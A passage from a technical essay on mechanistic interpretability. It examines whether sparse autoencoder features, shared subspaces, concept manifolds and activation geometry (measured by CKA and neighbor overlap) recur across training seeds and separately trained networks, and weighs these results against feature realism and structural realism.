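Which of them is right depends on what a researcher claims. For the activation (3, 3), $3d_1+3d_2$ and $\sqrt5\,d_3+\sqrt5\,d_4$ are equally accurate descriptions of the vector. But suppose that in the next layer, one neuron depends only on the first number and another depends only on the second. Removing the $d_1$ feature changes the activation to (0, 3), which affects only the first neuron. Removing $d_3$ changes it to (1, 2), which affects both. If the claim is that the network handles the two numbers separately, the first description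 is right and the second is wrong.

Barez and colleagues recommend interventions of this kind to test whether removing a feature removes the corresponding concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the expected behavior, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. If two dictionaries imply different mechanisms, they should give different results on these tests, and researchers can then reject one or both.

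Song and colleagues reply to pragmatists that even a merely useful set of features is more useful if it is stable. That is true when several groups want to share their interpretations, but Nelson and colleagues' results show that more repeatable features don't always work better. On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK was the most repeatable of their four SAEs, but it did worse than ordinary TopK at preserving the model's predictions, at detecting known concepts with single features, and on both tests of removing specific information. One of the removal tests may favor TopK, and the difference in detecting concepts was tiny (0.906 compared with 0.909). Still, a pragmatist choosing between the two on this evidence would pick TopK, even though it is less repeatable.

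## What recurs in one network when individual features do not

Retraining an SAE on a fixed network cannot change the network's activation geometry, so structural realists need to find something that could differ between seeds but doesn't. Two candidates are the subspaces that groups of features span (all the vectors that combinations of their directions can produce) and the curved surfaces that groups of features cover together. If these recur while individual features change, they are unusually direct evidence for structural realism, because differences between networks cannot affect the result.

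### Do unstable features share a subspace?

The three color arrows from the first section, 120 degrees apart in a plane, show how this could happen. Suppose one SAE learns these arrows and a second learns them rotated by 60 degrees. The highest cosine between the two sets is 0.5, so no feature has a match. But both sets span the whole plane, and nonnegative strengths on either set can reconstruct any point in it.

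Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable features of their 96 GPT-2 SAEs are like this. For each SAE, they put the directions of its unstable features side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$ with 768 rows. A singular value decomposition then finds a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the one that accounts for the most of these columns, and gives each a singular value $\sigma_k$, which is larger the more it accounts for. The effective rank measures how many of these directions matter:

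$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The three arrows have two equal singular values, so their effective rank is 2. Singular values of 3 and 1 would give about 1.75. Larger sets of features tend to have higher effective ranks, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared random samples of equal size:

| Share of other runs in which the features reappear | Effective rank divided by 768 | Effective rank |
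|---|---|---|
| At most 1 percent | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5 percent | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95 percent | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99 percent | 0.804 | 617 |

For comparison, 768 random directions would score about 0.80. The unstable features therefore occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but still a large part of the space.

The next step tests whether different seeds give the same subspace. Let $P_r^{(a)}$ be the projection onto the $r$ leading directions for the unstable features of seed $a$, and let $X^{(s)}$ contain the unstable features of seed $s$. The share of the second set that the first subspace explains is

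$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a\to s)}(r)=\frac{\lVert P_r^{(a)}X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}.$$

Every feature has length 1, so this is the average squared length left after projection. For the two sets of arrows, it is 1 at $r=2$. For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the average over all pairs of seeds was close to the value they got using the subspace from seed $s$ itself. They conclude that different seeds often produce different directions within a shared region.

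### What would happen by chance?

High-dimensional subspaces easily overlap by chance. A random subspace with $r$ of 768 dimensions explains, on average, $r/768$ of any set of directions, so 500 random dimensions would explain 65 percent. For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues compare the transfer between seeds with the fit within one seed, which is an upper bound, but they don't compare it with a random baseline. The transfer must still exceed that baseline, because the leading directions within one seed explain more than $r/768$ and those from another seed do almost as well.

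The leading principal components of the activations would be a harder baseline. All the SAEs learn from the same activations, so their features will tend to point in directions along which the activations vary. The principal components might therefore explain a seed's unstable features as well as another seed's unstable features do. If so, the shared subspace would be another consequence of the fixed activation geometry, not a separate discovery about features.

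Another of their tests partly addresses this worry. They trained a simple classifier to tell one SAE's unstable features from all its others by direction alone, then applied it to the features of a different SAE, where it performed almost as well. The F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the unstable features and raises few false alarms, was about 0.73 for features that never reappeared. If a tenth of all features were unstable, calling every feature unstable would score only 0.18. Unstable features therefore point in distinctive directions. But because the classifier uses a single flat boundary, the result shows only that unstable features tend to lie on the same side of that boundary, not that they fill a particular subspace.

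Even a subspace that passed every test would be of limited use at 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, because a safety monitor based on it would have to track most of the layer. About half of the dictionary's features also don't need a structural explanation of this kind, because they recur individually in almost every run.

### An artificial case with known features

To show how a shared subspace could produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, the rows of

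$$W=\begin{pmatrix} D\\ UV\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 80 rows of $D$ are features that point in unrelated directions. The other 20 features lie in a plane spanned by the two rows of $V$, and each row of $U$ gives one feature's coordinates in that plane. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen features, all at strength 1.

TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the first 80 features almost perfectly. Features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, and their directions matched the true ones less well. But the subspaces the SAEs learned for these features were clearly more similar across seeds than random subspaces. This comparison is missing for GPT-2. The two sets of features differed in the same way with other numbers of active features and other sizes of the shared subspace.

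The experiment shows that crowding features into a small subspace can make them individually unstable, but not that this happens in language models, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge. The parallel with GPT-2 is also loose. Every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four evenly spaced vectors, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, just above the usual matching threshold. If two SAEs each had just four well-spaced features in the same plane, all of those features would therefore match. A match rate of 0.25 means that the SAEs have too few features in the plane to cover it, or that their features point partly out of it, so a different choice of directions within the plane cannot be the whole explanation. Features have far more room to fail to match in a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, but sharing a subspace that large is also less informative.

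Feature realists can cite this experiment in their favor, because all 20 features in the plane exist by construction even though the SAEs failed to find them. They can also point out that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* doesn't guarantee recovery in such a case, since its condition on dictionaries rules out three atoms in one plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues also recovered some of the missing features. They selected activations in which exactly one unstable SAE feature was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other active features. If the SAE has those other features right, the remainder is approximately one true feature from the plane. They clustered the remainders and replaced the SAE's unstable directions with the cluster centers, which brought the dictionary much closer to the true features. This method requires knowing how many features to look for, and retraining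 the encoder around the new directions didn't improve reconstruction. Still, the activations contained information about individual features that the SAEs had missed.

The artificial case therefore fits epistemic structural realism at best, and it doesn't support the ontic version. Individual features exist behind the shared subspace, but ordinary SAE training doesn't reveal them.

### Several features, one curved surface

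Bhalla, Fel and colleagues propose a more specific kind of shared structure in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature in "Today it's 50 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the activation for the last token. Activations for days of the week formed a circle, those for years a spiral, and those for colors a bowl-shaped surface. They call these shapes manifolds but acknowledge that the term is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that the shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

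These shapes affect what the model does. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation in small steps from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

An SAE can represent a curved surface in three ways:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the surface, and the same group is active everywhere on it.
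- In shattering, each feature is active only on its own patch.
- In dilution, many features with overlapping patches share the work, and the SAE uses far more of them than the surface has dimensions.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which features divide up a surface. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account by Goodfire, the company behind the research, compares the features to the blind men in the proverb who each touch a different part of an elephant. In its temperature example, one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

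Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found dilution, in which adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a surface well beyond the number of dimensions it occupied. When the surface represented calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they became active once every decade, while others carried information about the decade.

Tiling could explain why features change with the seed. Suppose the plane of the three arrows contains a circle for the time of day. One SAE could have features centered on midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and another could have features centered on 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. No feature in one SAE would have a match in the other, yet both SAEs would represent the same circle, and neither choice of centers would be more correct.

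This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it by retraining SAEs with different seeds. Its closest evidence is in an appendix, where Bhalla and colleagues used optimal transport to compare different types of SAE. Agreement was weak for feature directions and only slightly better for feature activity on random text, but it was strong when they used only inputs from one surface, such as the set of temperature sentences. They conclude that the SAEs share "the geometric structures they collectively encode" and not the features themselves.

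The strong agreement is less surprising because the temperature sentences are nearly identical except for the temperature, which leaves little else for the sparse codes to reflect. Any two SAEs that reconstruct these activations well must have codes that change with temperature. Bhalla and colleagues similarly write that good reconstruction necessarily preserves the geometry of the activations. The agreement may therefore reflect the fixed geometry of the network. Repeating the comparison on equally narrow sets of sentences whose activations don't form a smooth surface would show how much of the agreement comes from the narrow choice of inputs.

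A stronger test would start from the features. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by their activity, without any information about which concepts to look for. Their method puts two features in the same group if they are active together unusually often, or if one is almost never active when the other is, as happens with features on different patches of a shattered surface. The method recovered the surfaces for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Grouping features by the cosine similarity of their directions didn't work.

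If researchers applied this method to SAEs from many seeds and kept finding the same surfaces, that would be much better evidence for structural realism, because this structure among the features could have failed to recur. Goodfire regards grouping features after training as a temporary solution and is developing methods that look for surfaces directly.

It is also unclear whether tiling explains the unstable features in GPT-2. Those features mostly respond to spelling, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test whether they lie on curved surfaces.

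### Different features with similar effects

SAEs could also agree on what their features do. *PhysSAE* makes such a claim about networks that solve physics equations. It trained three networks for each of six equations, and on each network three SAEs that differed only in seed. After one-to-one matching, only 1 to 2 percent of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The paper nevertheless reports that the features' effects are stable, and concludes that this stability belongs to the network's representation and not to any one SAE.

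To measure a feature's effect, the authors subtracted its contribution from the network's last hidden layer and recorded where the solution changed. They then calculated what share of all points in space and time accounted for 80 percent of the change. A low share means the effect is localized. The average share was 0.32 for SAE features and 0.59 for principal components.

However, these interventions used only one SAE per network. The stability is between separately trained networks, so it cannot show that SAEs with different features have similar effects in the same network. The paper reports a standard deviation between networks below 0.05 for four of the six equations, which is hard to reconcile with the spreads of 0.11 to 0.33 in its main results. Those spreads may be larger because they include differences between physical concepts.

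There is a deeper problem with the measure. The layer after the intervention is linear, so removing feature $k$ changes the solution at position $x$ and time $t$ by

$$\Delta u(x,t)=z_k(x,t)\,W_{\mathrm{out}}d_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's strength, $d_k$ its direction and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ the weights of the output layer. Only $z_k$ depends on position and time. The effect is therefore localized exactly when the feature's activity is, and the SAE's L1 penalty encourages that in every run. A simpler sparse dictionary scored 0.34, almost the same as the SAE, which also suggests that localization comes largely from sparsity. To support the paper's conclusion, one would have to repeat the interventions with all three SAEs on each network and check whether they change the same parts of the solution.

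### Are subspaces and surfaces just larger individuals?

If the same planes do recur across seeds, a feature realist can reply that researchers were looking for units of the wrong size. A direction is a one-dimensional subspace and a plane is a two-dimensional one, so anyone who says that planes are real and directions are not still believes in subspaces. If researchers can count these planes and recognize them from one run to the next, the planes seem to be individual things as much as features were supposed to be.

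Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, develop this idea into a method. Their block-sparse featurizer resembles a TopK SAE, but it chooses among small groups of directions called blocks:

$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g.$$

The rows of $D_g$ are the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is the vector of coordinates within it. The set $S$ contains the $k$ blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest. If we rotate the directions in a block and adjust its coordinates to match, the length of $z_g$ and the reconstruction stay the same. The choice of directions within a block is therefore arbitrary, and Fel and colleagues write that "the atomic unit is thus the subspace itself".

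Fel and colleagues applied the method to InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers had found neurons that each detect curves within a certain range of orientations. SAE features divide the orientations in a similar way. With this method, a single block was active for curves of every orientation, and the position within the block gave the orientation. They infer that the many separate SAE features are "an artifact of the featurizer".

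They also compared how many bits each method needs to describe the activations of DINOv3, an image model. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave shorter descriptions than single directions did. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the blocks used about three on average. By Dennett's criterion, the blocks plausibly capture real patterns, though a shorter description doesn't establish that the network computes with these units.

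Structural realists can accept such blocks without giving up their view of what is inside them. On the circle of weekdays, Wednesday's position between Tuesday and Thursday recurs, but there is no direction for Wednesday that every good description must include. This leads to a coherent mixed view that combines realism about individual surfaces with structural realism about the points on them. An ontic structural realist, however, would also have to explain the surfaces without treating them as individual objects.

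If blocks are the real units, they should recur across seeds, which SAE features did not. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this on artificial activations built from 128 known features, half of them line segments and half curved shapes. They trained ten featurizers that differed only in seed, each with 256 three-dimensional blocks. A single block almost always recovered each segment, sphere, helix or donut shape. The other shapes had a block of their own under some seeds but not others. Each of the 128 features had its own block in at least one run.

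When a feature didn't get its own block, two blocks often split it, each covering directions nearly perpendicular to the other's. Jerpelea and Ananthram changed the selection rule to make overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 percent. In the opposite error, up to three separate line segments shared one three-dimensional block. Mixing blocks of different sizes did not prevent this, because features got stuck in blocks of the wrong size early in training.

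Larger units therefore reduce the problem of instability but don't remove it. In the artificial data, the boundaries between features are known. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block featurizers on real image models, most features were spread over several blocks. Without known features for comparison, we cannot tell whether the method split single units or the network has no definite units of that size.

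## What separately trained networks share

Retraining a network can change its activation geometry, which retraining an SAE leaves fixed, so similar geometry across separately trained networks would be a real discovery. Laakso and Cottrell found that separately trained networks with a handful of hidden units arranged the same inputs in similar ways. Whether larger networks do too depends on how closely the arrangements have to agree and how much agreement to expect by chance.

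### Finding the corresponding layer

When Kornblith and colleagues proposed the similarity measure CKA in 2019, earlier work had suggested that the middle layers of networks with different starting weights have little in common. They tested similarity measures by comparing the layers of two such networks with the same architecture. If a measure is good, the layer it rates most similar to a given layer of the first network should be the one in the same position in the second.

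The check used ten image classifiers, each with ten layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It excluded each network's last layer, leaving nine, so guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (two versions) | 1.4% and 10.6% |
| The same after dropping weak directions (two versions) | 9.9% and 15.1% |
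| The same with directions weighted by importance | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Canonical correlation analysis finds combinations of neurons in one layer that correlate with combinations in another. Unlike CKA, its basic form does not weight directions by how much the activations vary along them.

CKA's lead did not carry over to language. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, and all the measures were far more accurate than guessing. Linear CKA identified the correct sublayer out of 12 in 74 to 96 percent of cases, depending on where in the sublayer the activations came from. One version of canonical correlation analysis was correct in 88 to 95 percent.

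Two networks can pass this check without having the same geometry. If every layer had a CKA of 0.4 with its counterpart and 0.3 with all other layers, the accuracy would be 100 percent. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the pattern of CKA scores between layers was almost the same for three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. This agreement is also indirect, because two networks can have the same pattern of similarity among their own layers even if their activations don't resemble each other.

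Kornblith and colleagues also found that the geometry shared by two of their image classifiers consisted mainly of the directions along which activations vary most. The shared part had far fewer dimensions than the layers themselves. In the layer just before the output, which has 64 units, it had about ten dimensions, one for each class of photograph. CKA was similar when they computed it separately for the photographs in each class, so the networks also shared some differences between photographs of the same class, in addition to the separation between classes that they had learned from the labels.

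Wider networks were more alike, with CKA approaching 1 as width increased. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues point out that superposition alone could produce such a rise, even if wider networks don't learn more similar features, because networks that store the same features in more dimensions tend to have a higher CKA.

### CKA between language models

For *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, published in November 2026, Iñigo Parra trained 25 models with the GPT-2 small architecture, using five seeds for each of five text collections. One collection contained simple English stories, and the other four contained computer code. Parra then ran all the models on the same 243 English sentences. The table gives the average CKA between seeds in the last eight of the 12 blocks. The last column is an estimate of how many directions carry substantial variation, taken from the block with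 the highest value.

| Training text | CKA between seeds | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.90 | 26 |
| Machine code | 0.86 | 3 |
| C | 0.81 | 30 |
| Python | 0.71 | 41 |
| Assembly | 0.69 | 19 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 | 83 |

The score of 0.90 supports the claim that activation geometry is stable, but the assembly models agree barely more than untrained networks do. This may be partly because the code models were reading English, which is unlike most of their training text. The assembly models had also seen only about a third of their training collection. The machine-code models can score high by agreeing on little more than three directions, because their activations vary mainly along those. The score for untrained networks comes from a single pair.

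Changing the training text altered the geometry much more than changing the seed. CKA between the English models and the code models was about 0.4 lower than among the English models, and the Python and C models had a CKA of 0.50 with each other. Kornblith and colleagues had likewise found that image classifiers trained on two different sets of photographs had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones.

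The predictions of language models also differ between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds at several points in training. The models became more alike early on, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again, though the smaller models never completed this last step. Agreement was higher for frequent tokens and function words than for rare tokens and content words, much as common SAE features recur across seeds more often than rare ones.

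### How high is CKA by chance?

One way to find a chance level is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activation for "cat" might be compared with the other network's activation for "bridge". CKA doesn't fall to zero. Its average over all shuffles of $m$ inputs is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{m-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

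PR is the participation ratio, the same measure of effective dimensions used in the table above. Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over $d$ directions, PR is $d$. Variances of 3 and 1 give a PR of 1.6.

The formula comes from averaging the second network's table of similarities over all shuffles. The averaged table has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. The first network's table always resembles a table of this form somewhat, because each input is similar to itself, and the resemblance grows as the activations vary more evenly in more directions.

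For two of Parra's English models, the chance level is at most about 26/242, or 0.11. It is about 0.01 for the machine-code models and can reach 0.34 for the random networks. Small sets of inputs are risky because they raise the chance level, which would be 0.41 with 50 inputs and 20 effective dimensions. When Shi and colleagues shuffled the inputs of pretrained models, the averages typically matched the formula to within 0.1 percent.

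Shuffling is a lenient baseline, since Parra's untrained networks scored 0.67, about twice their chance level. Two networks given the same inputs can agree simply because some of those inputs resemble each other. In an extreme example from *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random image networks by adding noise to every weight of a trained one. On 20 photographs, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on a similar task.

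To correct for this, Cui and colleagues subtracted from each network's table of similarities the best-fitting multiple of the table for the raw inputs. The scores then fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. The correction can also remove agreement that the networks learned, since both may have learned to preserve similarities that were already in the inputs.

The corrected score also didn't help in deep layers. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on one set of photographs with 50 networks trained on another and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, all 50 pairs did with the corrected score, while none or 28 percent did with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. In the last four blocks, no more than 4 percent did with either score.

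### Do better models become more alike?

A related dispute is whether networks converge as they improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input converge toward a shared statistical model of reality. According to Shi and colleagues, the evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, Huh's team compared the ten pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it with the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The share of neighbors in common grew as the models became more capable.

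Three replies appeared in 2026:

- Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for chance. The correlation between neighbor overlap and the rank of the language model hardly changed (0.85 before and 0.84 after), but for CKA it fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They concluded that models converge only on local neighborhoods, and called this the Aristotelian view.
- Koepke and colleagues used many more inputs. Overlap fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on fifteen million, and they concluded that models share only coarse structure.
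- You and colleagues compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with links of the smallest possible total length. Because the trees also became more alike, they argued that models converge on global relations too, though not on exact distances.

Shi and colleagues argue that these conclusions conflict partly because the studies used measures of different strength. Two networks can agree exactly in any of the following ways, from strongest to weakest:

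1. All distances between inputs are equal.
2. All distances are equal after rescaling one network by a constant. This is what a CKA of 1 requires.
3. The distances have the same order, so that both networks have the same closest pair, the same second-closest pair and so on.
4. Starting from any one input, the others have the same order of closeness.
5. Each input has the same $k$ nearest neighbors.

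Each kind of agreement implies those below it. Agreement on the order of all distances also implies identical spanning trees, but identical neighbors don't imply identical trees, or vice versa.

Two networks can rank the distances between inputs in the same order even when the distances themselves differ. Suppose one network places three inputs on a line, with distances of 1, 2 and 3 between the pairs. A second network places them in a triangle, where the same pairs have distances of 1, 1.1 and 1.2. The order of the distances and each input's nearest neighbor are the same, but CKA is only about 0.84.

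Anyone who says that networks share a structure has to specify which structure. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis implies that, in the ideal case, distances between the representations of inputs are the same across networks, but their evidence was about which inputs are nearest neighbors.

### What the ordering settles

The collapse that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly due to the larger number of inputs. As inputs are added, each one's ten nearest neighbors get closer to it, so the same test depends on finer differences. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But the overlap expected by chance, which is $k/(m-1)$ for $k$ neighbors and $m$ images, fell from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times.

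For pairs of Pythia-410M models trained with different seeds, neighbor overlap stayed almost constant as the number of image captions grew. Language models that differ only in seed therefore agree on both close neighbors and coarse groups, while vision and language models agree with each other much less on fine distinctions.

Comparing spanning trees mostly repeats a comparison of nearest neighbors. If no two distances are equal, the tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbor. These links made up about 85 percent of each tree and about 88 percent of the links that the vision and language models' trees shared. Shi and colleagues found that the trees agreed on the remaining links more than expected by chance, but they could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

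The disagreement over CKA comes partly from how Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, took the highest score and then corrected it. Larger language models often have layers with more effective dimensions, which raises the chance level. In the LLaMA-1 family, the highest CKA with vision models rose by 0.014 from the 7-billion to the 30-billion-parameter model, while the chance threshold rose by 0.033. The correction therefore turned a rising trend into a falling one.

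When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each model, corrected CKA still rose with size in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right because the trends are fragile. Two of the families had only three sizes each, and in a third, BLOOMZ, the trend at middle layers reversed completely when the researchers skipped a step that clips extreme values.

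Agreement was also modest. In BLOOMZ, the highest CKA with vision models was between 0.34 and 0.38, and the chance threshold was between 0.14 and 0.18. The models order distances differently as well as stretching the scale differently. If only the stretching differed, a rising curve could convert one model's distances into the other's. Such a curve explained about 0.1 percent or less of the discrepancy beyond what a straight line explained, and more than 10 percent remained unexplained even after more flexible fits.

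### Why runs can differ even with unlimited data

Networks that do the same task equally well can still have different geometry. Shi and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder with no sparsity penalty, which compresses an input $x$ into a shorter vector $Ex$ and reconstructs it as $\hat x=WEx$. Here the autoencoder stands in for the network under study, and $Ex$ is its activation. For any invertible matrix $V$, replacing $E$ with $VE$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ leaves every reconstruction the same. The task therefore doesn't determine how far the activations are stretched in each direction.

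The starting weights determine it instead, as a case with single numbers shows. The encoder multiplies its input by $e$ and the decoder multiplies the result by $w$, so reconstruction is perfect whenever $ew=1$. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes $e^2-w^2$. If this difference is $\lambda$ at the start and training reaches perfect reconstruction with $w=1/e$, then $e^2-1/e^2=\lambda$, which gives

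$$e^2=\frac{\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+4}}{2}.$$

Now suppose the activation has two such coordinates, and the corresponding inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. One run starts with $\lambda=0$ for both and ends with $e^2=1$ for both. Another starts with 1.5 and −1.5 and ends with $e^2=2$ and $e^2=0.5$. Both reconstruct perfectly, but the CKA between their activations is

$$\frac{2+0.5}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{2^2+0.5^2}}\approx 0.86.$$

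More generally, the theorem shows that two runs with independent random starting weights have a CKA below 1 with probability 1, and that more training data does not remove the difference. But if the starting weights are small, every $\lambda$ is close to zero and the runs end up nearly alike.

Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, removes the difference in this model. When $e$ and $w$ are single numbers, it penalizes $e^2+w^2$. For a given product $ew$, this sum is smallest when $e$ and $w$ have the same size, so the best solution no longer depends on where training started.

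Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by training linear autoencoders. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99 at any finite sample size, and neither did any of 500 pairs trained as if on unlimited data. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably at 4,096 examples or more.

Even without weight decay, anything that a linear formula can compute from the activations of one best solution for a given sample, another linear formula can compute from those of any other. The solutions therefore share a subspace rather than a set of distances, which resembles what Gerasimov and colleagues propose for unstable SAE features. Shi and colleagues expect starting weights and regularization to have a similar effect in SAEs, changing single directions more than the subspaces they span, but they do not test this.

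The theorem also makes both low and high CKA scores harder to use as evidence. A low score might reflect an arbitrary stretch that the next layer undoes, and a high score might be partly due to how the networks were trained. For example, all of Parra's models were trained with weight decay, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Where the theory fails

Shi and colleagues report that several of their predictions failed in networks more realistic than linear autoencoders, where the theorem's assumptions don't hold. They trained image classifiers ending in a linear layer and compared the activations just before it. Weight decay worked as expected, and with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances up to scale. But with the same number of images and no weight decay, all 96 pairs still agreed on nearest neighbors, which the researchers had predicted would not happen reliably.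 Small starting weights helped less than predicted. Even after the researchers removed the arbitrary stretch, some disagreement between runs remained, from sources that the theorem doesn't cover.

A second theorem fared worse than the first. It concerns contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar activations to related inputs, such as two crops of the same photograph. In an idealized model, two different contrastive objectives produce different distances between activations but rank those distances in the same order. If this were also true of trained networks, it would support structural realism, because a definite relation would survive a change of method.

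In the image networks that Shi and colleagues trained, activation geometry depended on the training objective. On 2,048 test images, two networks trained with the same objective shared 72 percent of each image's ten nearest neighbors for one objective and 64 percent for the other. Networks trained with different objectives shared 31 percent, still far above the chance level of 0.5 percent, so the two kinds of network do share some structure. All 64 mixed-objective pairs differed more than a reference set of same-objective pairs on every measure, including nearest neighbors and the order of distances.

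Shi and colleagues kept the same training objective and varied only its temperature, which controls how strongly training concentrates on the most similar images. Networks trained at two different temperatures agreed on the subspace measure in all 64 pairs but failed every other test of agreement. The geometry of these networks is stable when only the seed changes, but not when the training objective changes.

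### Which features do separate networks share?

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) uses CKA to compare all 435 pairs of models from 30 seeds, but cautions that CKA cannot show which features networks share.

Before SAEs, researchers looked for shared neurons. According to Kornblith and colleagues, Wang and colleagues searched in 2018 for groups of neurons in two networks that were linear combinations of each other, and found only very small groups in the middle layers. Later measurements with CKA indicated that such layers were much more similar. The contrast between unmatched units and similar geometry is therefore older than SAEs, and it also occurs with neurons, which are part of the original network rather than the product of a second training run.

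Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found that some neurons respond to the same text across GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. They scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, minus its highest correlation after a random rotation of that model's neurons. By this score, a smaller share of neurons recurred in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues warn that the subtracted baseline might grow with model size, as it does for CKA, so this comparison doesn't show that larger models have fewer neurons in common.

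For SAEs, the main claim of agreement between language models comes from *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan et al., 2024). Ghosh and colleagues summarize its result as showing that the spaces SAE features span are similar across different language models. This claim about the features as a group could be true if most features had a counterpart in the other model, as realists expect, or if the features differed but stood in similar relations to one another, which would suit structural realists better.

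Similarity between whole feature spaces also has to be compared with a suitable baseline, because large dictionaries normally span the layer's entire activation space, and dictionaries that reconstruct similar activations will share some structure for that reason alone.

Researchers have found less agreement when matching features directly between models. In the comparison of Gemini and Nemotron embedding models described earlier, about 8 percent of features in the largest SAEs had a counterpart in the other model whose activity correlated at 0.7 or more. Ognev and colleagues found higher correlations among four language models when they trained one dictionary for all of them, though their training method encouraged such correlations.

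Low match rates between networks can come from the SAEs alone. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counts two features as matched if each is the other's nearest neighbor and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features matched between SAEs that were trained on the same Gemma or Llama model and differed only in seed. These rates are far below the 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose found with their strict rule, so they probably reflect how these SAEs were trained more than they reflect the models.

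More than half of Gemini's features matched across seeds at a width of 32,768, so the SAEs alone are less likely to explain the 8 percent agreement with Nemotron. But the two figures are not strictly comparable, because one comes from matching directions and the other from matching activity. The SAEs in the comparison between models were also four times as wide, which usually lowers agreement.

### Features and geometry in the same networks

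The most useful evidence would come from measuring both kinds of agreement on the same networks, and two studies discussed earlier provide some for image models. Khosla and Williams's rotation test suggests that separately trained classifiers share individual axes as well as geometry. Liu, Issa and colleagues' comparison of SAE codes is harder to interpret because they trained the SAEs jointly.

For language models that differ only in seed, the best-known measurements of activation geometry and of SAE features come from different networks. Parra trained no SAEs on the English models with a CKA of 0.90, and the main seed studies of SAEs compared only SAEs trained on the same network.

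PolyPythias, a public collection of language models with ten training runs per size, would make the fair test described earlier possible. Shi and colleagues have already used some of these runs to measure neighbor overlap.

Ten runs could refute a claim of stability but not establish one, because they form only five pairs with no run in common. Shi and colleagues require 95 percent confidence that more than nine in ten pairs agree. Even if every pair agreed, meeting that standard would take at least 29 pairs with no network in common, or 58 separately trained networks.
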